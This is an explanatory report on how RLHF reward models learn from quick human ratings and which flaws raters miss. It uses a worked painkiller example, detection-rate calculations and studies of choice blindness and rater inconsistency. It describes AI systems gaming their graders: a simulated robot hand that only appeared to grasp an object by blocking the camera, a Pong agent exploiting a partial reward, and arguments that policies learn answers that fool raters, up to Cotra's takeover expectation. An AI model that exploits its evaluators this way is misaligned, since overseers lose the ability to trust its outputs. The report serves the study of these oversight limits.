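# Reward models and the blind spots of quick human ratings

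## How human judgments become an automatic grader

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output. To build one, developers ask people, called raters (or annotators or labellers), to compare outputs, usually two answers to the same prompt. They then fit the model to the raters' recorded choices, called preference data, so that it predicts which answer people prefer. The reward model can then automatically grade millions of outputs that no rater will read. Developers use its scores to train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described it as developers' primary strategy for adapting large language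 models before release. It is still in use, now alongside other sources of reward.

### The dispute over what people would notice

RLHF bears on an older dispute about AI systems that pursue badly specified goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for one such failure, in which a system does what people asked in a way they neither foresaw nor wanted. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of an AI told to make people smile, which manipulates their facial muscles or neurochemistry instead of making them happier.

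*Edge instantiation*, an article on the same problem, argues that such results are the rule rather than bad luck. When a system maximises a score, whatever the scoring rule leaves unconstrained tends to end up at an extreme value, so the top-scoring solution would often seem bizarre to people. For example, a system whose score rises with the amount of water in a cauldron floods the workplace. If its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds helpers that move the rest.

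A common reply is that people would notice a misbehaving AI before it did serious harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would promptly shut it down and redesign it. The paper argues that any system with so little common sense would fail tests in minor settings long before anyone gave it consequential work. Ben Garfinkel made a related point about deception in a 2020 interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He argued that if AI improves gradually, people should see failed or minor attempts at deception before a catastrophic one.

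*Edge instantiation* warns that early failures may be mild and easy to patch, and that developers who patch them may wrongly conclude that they have dealt with the whole tendency. In the Cold Takes appendices to *Without Specific Countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra expects that scaling up training on human feedback and automated rewards will eventually end in an AI takeover, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and modify the training to remove it. Cotra thinks a change of strategy could avoid this.

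Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind trials of a working system, where somebody sees the robot come back with stolen paperclips. During training, people read only a small share of what the system produces. If perverse results are to count against the system at that stage, something has to stand in for human readers, and in RLHF that is the grader.

### A sample of judgments, used many times over

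Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised this arrangement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari game players on goals that were hard to write as a formula. Training took hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which was too much for a person to reward directly. Instead, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment (about 0.1%, according to the paper's conference abstract), and a reward model scored the rest.

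In what this report calls amortized oversight, developers collect human judgments once, on a sample of outputs, and reuse them through the grader on every later output. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a separate reward model cut the amount of interaction people had to judge by a factor of roughly 1,000. For one Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. At the same wage, judging everything by hand would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

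Systems trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also trained a simulated robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, which they supplied themselves in under an hour. Most people can recognize a backflip, though it is unclear how anyone would write a formula for one.

These results are old and the tasks were simple, but they already showed the limits of judging short clips. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques in the joints. The team removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque, so the comparison with the true reward left out something raters could not have judged. On the game Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human labels. The team suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

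Krakovna and colleagues later encountered a clearer case with a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. According to Casper and colleagues, raters saw only a two-dimensional picture, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Raters can see all of a written answer, but Casper and colleagues note that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect as a restricted view.

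### The objection in premises

A conspicuous flaw is one that most raters notice with the time and tools they have while labelling, such as an insult, an answer that stops halfway, or a reply to a different question. Other flaws show up only under scrutiny, which means checking with enough time, expertise and tools to establish whether an output is right. A blind spot is a kind of flaw that scrutiny would find but that raters mostly miss under labelling conditions. Whether something counts as a blind spot depends as much on those conditions as on the flaw. For example, an ordinary rater may miss a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist would notice at once.

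The objection to relying on a grader then runs as follows.

1. Raters judge quickly, with less time, expertise or equipment than scrutiny requires.
2. Their labels record preferences based on what they noticed. A flaw that a rater missed leaves no mark on that rater's label.
3. Developers fit the grader to the labels, so its scores follow what raters noticed and liked.
4. Developers train the policy to score well with the grader.

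Training therefore pushes the policy away from obvious flaws much more strongly than from flaws that raters miss. When a missed flaw makes an answer more attractive, training pushes the policy towards it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a harsher version in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors and gives higher scores to the cases that fool people. Fitting the ratings more accurately does not help, because the errors are part of what the grader has to fit. Casper and colleagues make the same point in more ordinary terms, saying that the labels measure approval and that a policy can exploit the difference between what people approve of and what is good.

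Some steps in this argument are less certain than others. In RLHF, developers train the policy on the grader's scores by definition. How hastily raters work varies by project, though Casper and colleagues point out that raters are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. The claim about labels holds for each rater separately, but if a careful minority catches a flaw, their choices still enter the data. The weakest step may be the one from labels to grader. Developers usually build a language grader from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, including medical text, and such a model could in principle extend a few well-founded judgments to cases where raters would have made mistakes.

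### From two answers to a trained policy

Suppose a person who takes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure tablet, asks a chatbot which painkiller to buy for a sore back. Answer A is warm and well laid out, and recommends ibuprofen with food. Answer B is clumsier, but it recommends paracetamol and explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with an ACE inhibitor, strain the kidneys. A pharmacist would prefer B, but a rater with no medical training and a minute to compare the two would find both plausible and think A reads better.

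When the rater picks A, developers add the question, the two answers and the choice to the preference data. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people make them more consistently than they assign absolute scores. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The data don't include the reason for the choice, so a rater who liked A's tone and a rater who believed ibuprofen was the safer drug leave identical records.

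**The formula.** To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The grader assigns each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, it rises to 73%, and if A leads by three points, to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Only gaps matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. In the 2017 experiments, a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments, but a chatbot's grader normally scores the answer as a whole. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty,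 tone, format and length as part of what goes into this single score, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison.

Training adjusts the grader so that its predicted probabilities match the raters' choices. For each record, the penalty is −log of the probability that the grader gave to the rater's choice. If the grader scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Suppose 100 raters see the pair and 80 choose A, the ibuprofen answer. The total penalty is smallest when the predicted probability of A is 80%, which means A scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, above B. This calculation uses the raters' votes but no information about kidneys. If the raters had been pharmacists and 90 had chosen B, the same procedure would have put B ahead by 2.20 points, because it fits careful judgments in the same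 way as hasty ones.

In practice, a pair of answers may get only one label. The grader is a neural network that reads the question and an answer, and it has to fit all the raters' choices with one set of parameters. It therefore comes to rely on features that predict choices across many pairs, which lets it score answers nobody has rated. These features may include layout and friendliness, as well as medical errors if raters caught enough of them.

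Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes err even when one option is clearly better. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The allowance suits slips of attention that fall evenly on both sides. It does not correct for mistakes about a drug interaction that most raters have never heard of, because those mistakes all favour the same answer and the fitting procedure cannot distinguish them from a preference.

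During training, the chatbot answers each new question several times and the grader scores every answer, so nobody needs to read them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method that compares each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

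Left to itself, this process would chase high scores wherever it found them, including in strange text quite unlike anything the raters compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, so that training maximises the average of

r(answer) − β × (drift from the starting model)

Here the drift is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets its weight. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of text that the grader has some basis for scoring. It contains no medical information, so if the starting model already tended to recommend ibuprofen, staying close to that model does not help the patient.

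Casper and colleagues note that developers usually repeat this cycle several times, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues tested a system that played Pong using only labels collected at the beginning of training. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Human error played no part, because the labels came from the game's true score. The grader had captured only part of the goal, so training could reward behavior that missed the rest. The best case for the argument that people would notice is a failure like this one, because anyone watching would have spotted the endless volley and fresh labels would bring it into the grader's data.

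### Where human ratings sit in present training

By 2026, human comparisons supplied only part of the reward in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF beside two other approaches. One uses automatic checks as the reward, mainly in mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a known solution. In the other, an AI judge (a general language model instructed to grade) assesses an answer against each item in a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Developers also combine them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that Chen and colleagues got better results from combining automatic checks on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended ones than from using either alone.

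Choosing between these methods mostly means deciding which drawback to accept. Reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes, while automatic checks are reliable but work only when a program can verify the outcome. Recent technical reports from AI developers suggest that rubrics and programmatic checks also matter in large-scale training. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much weight each developer still gives to human comparisons. Lambert calls preference data collection the most opaque part of the process and considers the link between that data and a model's eventual behaviour largely unaudited.

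So the objection applies to fewer kinds of grader than it did in 2017. Fatigue doesn't affect a program that runs code against its tests, and the program's misses are unrelated to a rater's haste. Rubrics and AI judges are closer to the original case. Yang and colleagues group them with reward models as reusable evaluators whose standards still trace back to people. In the painkiller example, a rubric item such as "checks for interactions with the user's medicines" might well make the ibuprofen answer fail, but somebody has to think of the item first, and the judge has to apply it correctly.

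### Noticing or inattention

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, held in early writing on reward design that the best one can hope for from human overseers is that they judge correctly when a case is sufficiently obvious, and that their judgment is a noisy proxy when things get complicated.

A reward model may apply what human raters notice to every output. If raters caught a dangerous dose in a few hundred comparisons, the model would then give lower scores to dangerous doses in all later answers, which would be too many for any team to read. Obvious cases would be enough to prevent perverse results like the flooded workplace, because those results are obvious too. A good reward model might even learn from these cases what makes advice dangerous, and lower the scores of subtler examples.

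A reward model may instead reproduce only the raters' inattention. It would then apply the fixed standard of a hurried, one-minute judgment to every answer, and the policy would have ample opportunity to find flawed answers that meet it.

The painkiller example shows how to tell these possibilities apart. If the grader picks up raters' ability to notice errors, it should mark down the ibuprofen answer at least as often as raters catch the interaction, and drug errors of every kind should become rarer during training. If it picks up only their inattention, the chatbot's answers should become warmer, tidier and free of obvious blunders while hidden drug errors persist or multiply. The result could also vary by type of flaw, since a grader might reflect both raters' knowledge of dangerous doses and their ignorance of drug interactions.

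## What raters notice and miss while labelling

### A flaw outside the picture

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object because it had moved in front of it. The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge.

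Even careful evaluators could have made this mistake, because the picture did not show how far the hand was from the object. Someone who replayed the clip for an hour would have seen the same overlap. Developers can catch raters who carelessly overlook what is on the screen by planting questions that anyone who is reading will get right, and can then retrain or replace them. But a careful rater who cannot see the flaw will pass those tests and still give the wrong label. To get a better label, developers have to change what the rater can see or find a rater who knows more.

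In the painkiller example, the rater can read the whole answer and lacks only the medical knowledge to judge it. Rereading the answer would not supply that knowledge, but a short search might. Whether raters search depends on their time, pay and instructions.

### Time, pay and permission to check

Published timings range from seconds to minutes. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people compared summaries of passages from books. Raters compared pieces of code for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) and long answers to deliberately difficult questions for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges on very long videos, collected human choices between pairs of answers. The raters did much the same work whether their judgments were used to train a model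 or test one.

| What people compared | Typical time per comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two video clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | Christiano and colleagues |
| Two pieces of code, giving a number | about 40 seconds | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |
| Two summaries of a book passage | about 1.5 minutes, plus 2.5 minutes to read the passage | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* |
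| Two long answers to a difficult question | about 7 minutes | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
| Two answers about very long videos | 7–11 minutes | *PlaylistEval* |
| Two pieces of code, giving written reasons | about 10 minutes | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |

The two rows for code show how much rating speed depends on what raters are asked to do. Raters who gave only a number got through about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, which leaves hardly anyone time to run both programs. Raters who also wrote down their reasons got through about six an hour. Extra questions do not always slow raters this much. When raters of long answers also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the work took only 9% longer, probably because they already had to read both answers closely to choose between them.

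Pay varies just as widely. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned $8.23 an hour on average for *PlaylistEval*, while the legal experts a contractor recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned between $100 and $150. Some projects pay by the hour and others by the task. Anthropic used both when collecting data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers found it easier to encourage very good work on a platform where they could pay by the hour. But Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

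Anthropic told these raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Anyone could have found a dead link by clicking on it, but the job did not require that. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the researchers went further and asked crowd workers not to check facts against outside sources while they compared answers about 266 common misconceptions.

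Most projects do check that raters are paying attention. *PlaylistEval* made one in ten items a trivial question and threw out all the ratings of anyone who got one wrong. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large preference dataset, asked for written reasons on 28% of choices and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks. These checks select for attention and effort, so a rater with no medical training who reads every word and writes thoughtful comments would pass them all and could still choose the ibuprofen answer.

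Developers also measure how often raters agree. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 72.6% in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and 73% in *WebGPT* (2021), whose labellers mostly had university degrees. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

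These agreement figures are weak evidence of whether the labels are right. On one set of summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so disagreement alone does not show that hired labellers are sloppy. A group in which nobody knows that ibuprofen can interact with ACE inhibitors might also agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer. The researchers usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, which left most labels without a second opinion.

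### What moves an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which errors people penalise when nobody tells them what to look for. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets.

One group of crowd workers marked each output for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, repeating itself, getting facts wrong or misrepresenting material in the request. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Only the error markers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Quality raters earned 30 pence per pair of outputs, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than about 83 seconds on each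 pair.

The researchers then used a regression to predict the quality scores from the marked errors. Each weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresented requests also lowered the score, but by much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but these were also the rarest (harmful content hardly ever appeared), so the experiment cannot show how raters would treat them if they were more common.

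Hosking and colleagues tested raters' attention by including answers to a different question. Raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so carelessness cannot account for much of the low weight they gave to facts. Refusals are easy to see when reading an answer, whereas finding a wrong date means looking it up. The people who marked errors also agreed more about refusals than about factual errors, scoring 0.94 and 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

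The small weight on facts has other possible causes. Quality raters may have noticed minor factual slips and not minded them. The people who marked errors were also least reliable on facts, and their mistakes would pull the estimated weight towards zero even if quality raters cared a lot about accuracy.

A second experiment suggests that failure to notice errors plays a large part. It mainly tested how an assertive tone affects error-spotting, but it included answers in the models' ordinary style. Crowd workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of those answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of a subset they checked themselves. If every mark the crowd made was correct, it caught roughly one error in five, even though the workers' job was to look for errors. The estimate is rough because the researchers checked 300 answers across five writing styles, which leaves about 60 in the ordinary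 style. The crowd figure also pools several people's marks, so some individuals may have caught errors that the majority missed.

First impressions also seem to affect what raters notice. People marking errors reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in answers that belonged to a different question, even though neither fault depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether an answer is good and then find errors to match. When people went through a list of errors before scoring overall quality, their scores followed the errors more closely for almost every error type, so what raters miss depends partly on what they are asked to check.

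### Defending a choice they did not make

Even a rater who has read both answers carefully may not hold the resulting preference firmly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

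Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's preference data, side by side. Participants picked the better answer in each pair. After ten of the pairs, Wu showed them a single answer on a second page, presented it as their choice and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Wu sorted the written reasons with the help of AI models and checked the results by hand. In 42 cases (21%), people praised something that appeared only in the swapped-in answer. One participant had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, the "morning star". When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate. In 69 cases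 (34.5%), the reason fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, yet they did not object to the swap. The other 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either answer.

The 91% figure does not show that 91% of labels are worthless, because labelling platforms do not swap answers and would have recorded the participant's original choice, which may have been sound. The second page also showed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it against. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so, and some may have noticed but said nothing. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

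The study casts doubt on the common safeguard of asking raters for written reasons to confirm that they have thought about their choices. A fifth of the reasons participants gave defended a choice they had not made. Participants also matched the original labels in Anthropic's data 56.1% of the time, not far above chance.

Language models had a different weakness when Wu tried them as raters. When Wu calmly told them that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected, nine of fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead told them that the rejected answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the models usually gave in, with a median rate of 91.4% across the thirteen that Wu could compare cleanly.

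Wu then tested how much unreliable labels harm a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, swapped the winner and loser in a random 10% to 50% of them, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the results. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

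Under the Bradley–Terry formula, random labelling errors can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing their order. In the painkiller example, answer A gets 80% of the votes, which puts it 1.39 points ahead. Randomly swapping 30% of the labels leaves A with 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the votes and cuts its lead to 0.49, but the grader still ranks the pair correctly. A halved gap is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Training methods that divide scores by their spread within a group would also largely restore the scale.

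Swapping labels also made the order of the answers less accurate, and the order matters more. When Wu swapped 30% of labels at random, the smaller grader reversed the clean grader's ranking on about a fifth of test pairs. When Wu concentrated the same number of swaps on the closest pairs, where a rater's choice is probably least reliable, the smaller grader reversed the ranking on 40% of test pairs.

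In a final test, a chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu took the answer that each damaged grader scored highest and had the clean grader score it. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. The damaged grader had learned to give longer answers higher scores, and its own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from grew.

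A developer who watched only those rising scores would have seen steady progress. The clean grader used as the standard was trained on ratings from the same crowd workers, so the test could reveal damage from random swaps but not a flaw that all those workers had missed.

### Labels without a settled preference

Swapped answers are an artificial test, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for instability in data that other teams had already collected. They start from an old result in opinion research. When interviewers asked people the same political questions months apart, many answered so inconsistently that they seemed to have no opinion to report. Similarly, some raters may have a settled preference, some may form one on the spot from whatever stands out, and some may have none but click a button because the task requires it.

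The PRISM dataset contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful prompts are, both on a 100-point scale. Researchers searched both datasets for cases where one person had rated two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings, which began with "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

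In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings can bias a dataset as well as add noise, so collecting more of them will not necessarily help. They also report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

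The 18.6% figure needs careful interpretation. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favour severe raters because of how the scale works. Filtering would then change many verdicts even if the excluded raters were no less thoughtful. A changed verdict also doesn't show which version was right, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They accept that people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

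Most reward models learn from comparisons rather than scores, but comparisons can also be unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between answers that made different use of a chatbot's memory of the user, then repeated some of the choices three days later. They chose the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first called one answer slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the differences between answers were subtle. The team responded by testing models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better. Anthropic also left out comparisons where the rater's preference was the weakest possible.

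Dropping weak preferences removes some labels that are little better than chance, but it would not help with the painkiller example. Almost everyone firmly prefers healthy kidneys, yet a rater may choose the ibuprofen answer with complete confidence because of a false belief about the drug. That rater would give the same wrong label three days later, and so would appear consistent.

### Whether speed is to blame

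If haste caused most of the misses, slower raters should catch more errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides a large test of this, although its participants checked facts instead of comparing answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors. They measured accuracy on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

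Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), and people took an average of 55 seconds over a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. But when the researchers divided people into four groups by time spent and allowed for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, those who spent more time were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also raised more false alarms. Slower work probably did help somewhat. The simple correlation may not show this because it measures a straight-line relationship, which a few people who wander off and leave the page open can hide.

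The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. Each rate is based on very few tables, so one confusing table could shift it considerably. Still, the gap is far too wide to be explained by pace, since the same people worked through all the tables in one sitting.

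Lack of motivation did not seem to be the problem either. Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. But people rejected fewer figures when they had to do the small extra work of typing in the right figure for each one they rejected.

The raters in this study chose their own pace. Those who took longer may have been checking more thoroughly, or may simply have been confused, so the study cannot show what would happen if a developer gave every rater twice as long. It does suggest that time helps most when a rater knows how to use it. A rater can compare two numbers in a minute, but someone who has misunderstood an accounting rule can spend ten minutes applying it wrongly.

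Psychologists have found that people often decide faster when their preference is strong, so a quick label could be more trustworthy than a slow one. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to apply this by training reward models to put a wider gap between two answers' scores when the rater had chosen quickly. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labelled each pair of chatbot answers, and compared response times only within the same rater's work, because some people are faster than others.

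The timings were a poor guide. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the labelling form may be responsible, because the time recorded also included rating the strength of the preference, scoring separate qualities and justifying the choice. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how fast people judge when they only have to choose. Raters' own statements of how strongly they felt helped only slightly, and that gain could have been chance. Agreement among the four raters worked better, raising scores on a separate test of reward models by 3 percentage points over standard training. Most large preference datasets lack that signal because only one person labels each pair.

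## When missed errors average out and when they do not

A grader won't necessarily favour flawed answers just because few raters notice the flaws. Raters who miss a flaw still have to choose an answer. If they split evenly, their votes cancel out and the few who noticed the flaw decide the result, but if they lean towards the flawed answer, they can outvote those few. A short calculation with made-up rates shows how far they must lean for that to happen.

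### Two numbers that decide the outcome

Suppose raters compare a correct answer, C, with a flawed one, E. A rater notices the flaw with probability d, the detection rate, and then picks C. A rater who misses it judges on everything else, such as tone and layout, and picks E with probability q. E wins only when a rater both misses the flaw and likes E better:

P(E preferred) = (1 − d) × q

A grader that fits these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two answers scores whose gap is the log-odds of that probability:

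r(E) − r(C) = log(P / (1 − P))

| Raters who notice the flaw (d) | Share of the others who pick E (q) | P(E preferred) | Score gap, E minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.63 | +0.53 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.42 | −0.32 |

In the top row, 90 of 100 raters miss the flaw and split 45 to 45 between C and E. The ten who notice it give C a lead of 55 to 45, so the grader penalises the flaw. In the middle row, ten raters again notice, but the other 90 favour E by 63 to 27, and the flawed answer scores half a point higher than the correct one. In the bottom row, 40 raters notice and the other 60 give E only 42 votes, so C leads 58 to 42 and the grader penalises the flaw again.

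The break-even detection rate is the value of d at which P is exactly one half:

d* = 1 − 1/(2q)

If 70% of the raters who miss the flaw prefer E (q = 0.7), the penalty returns once more than about 29% of all raters notice the flaw. This threshold falls to 17% if only 60% of the unaware raters prefer E, and rises to 37.5% if 80% do and 50% if all do. If the unaware raters have no preference, or prefer C, the penalty returns if any raters notice the flaw.

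In the painkiller example, 80 of 100 raters chose the ibuprofen answer. Suppose five of the 100 knew about the drug interaction and chose the other answer. Then 80 of the remaining 95 preferred ibuprofen, so q is about 0.84 and the break-even rate is about 41%. About eight times as many raters would have to know about the interaction before the grader scored the ibuprofen answer lower than the other one.

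Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study caught roughly one in five factual errors while looking for errors. At that rate, the grader rewards a flawed answer once more than 62.5% of the people who miss the flaw prefer it. A friendlier tone or tidier layout could plausibly produce that modest preference.

### What more labels do

Collecting more labels has opposite effects in the top two rows of the table. The figures below give the chance that a simple majority of raters prefers the flawed answer when 10% notice the flaw.

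| Number of labels | Unaware raters split evenly | 70% of unaware raters prefer E |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 91% |
| 101 | 16% | over 99% |
| 785 | 0.2% | almost 100% |

When unaware raters split evenly, their errors are noise, which can give the wrong result in a small sample but almost never does in a large one. When they lean towards E, the errors are bias, and extra labels make the wrong result more likely. A developer's chance of getting the right answer by accident then falls from about 9% with 25 labels to practically zero with 785.

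A developer can therefore solve the problem by buying more labels of the same kind if raters are merely inattentive, but not if they also tend to favour the flawed answer.

### The price of a rare catch

Removing noise can still be expensive. Suppose a developer wants to tell a true preference rate of 45% from an even split, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation is

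n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 comparisons

If only 1% of raters notice the flaw, E wins 49.5% of the time. The difference from an even split is a tenth as large, so the developer needs a hundred times as many comparisons, about 78,400. With only 784, the majority would favour the flawed answer nearly 40% of the time.

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) derives a general bound with the same shape. A majority vote over T relevant comparisons is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²), where ε is the distance from an even split. If raters who miss the error split evenly, ε is half the detection rate, so halving the detection rate quadruples the number of labels needed for the same bound.

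These are relevant comparisons, meaning ones where an answer contains the flaw. Gaikwad calculates that if a share α of prompts is relevant, a developer has to go through about T/α prompts to find T relevant ones. The flaw would have to appear in one of every 205 of Anthropic's roughly 160,000 comparisons to yield 784 relevant ones, which is possible for a common mistake. To yield 78,400, it would have to appear in almost half. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, count 28,264 labelled samples in HelpSteer, another public dataset, so it could not yield 78,400 even if every sample contained the flaw.

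If hidden drug interactions turn up in one comparison in 1,000, even the smaller target takes 784,000 comparisons, nearly five times Anthropic's total. A developer who can identify the relevant prompts in advance can avoid collecting many of these comparisons by sending only those prompts to raters. But to do that, the developer has to know about the blind spot, or at least suspect where it is.

A grader doesn't run a significance test, so these numbers are only a guide to scale. They also depend on how broadly the grader groups flaws. If it learns dangerous drug combinations as one kind of mistake, labels about other medicines count towards the 784, but if it learns each combination separately, most combinations will never get enough labels.

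### What the calculation takes for granted

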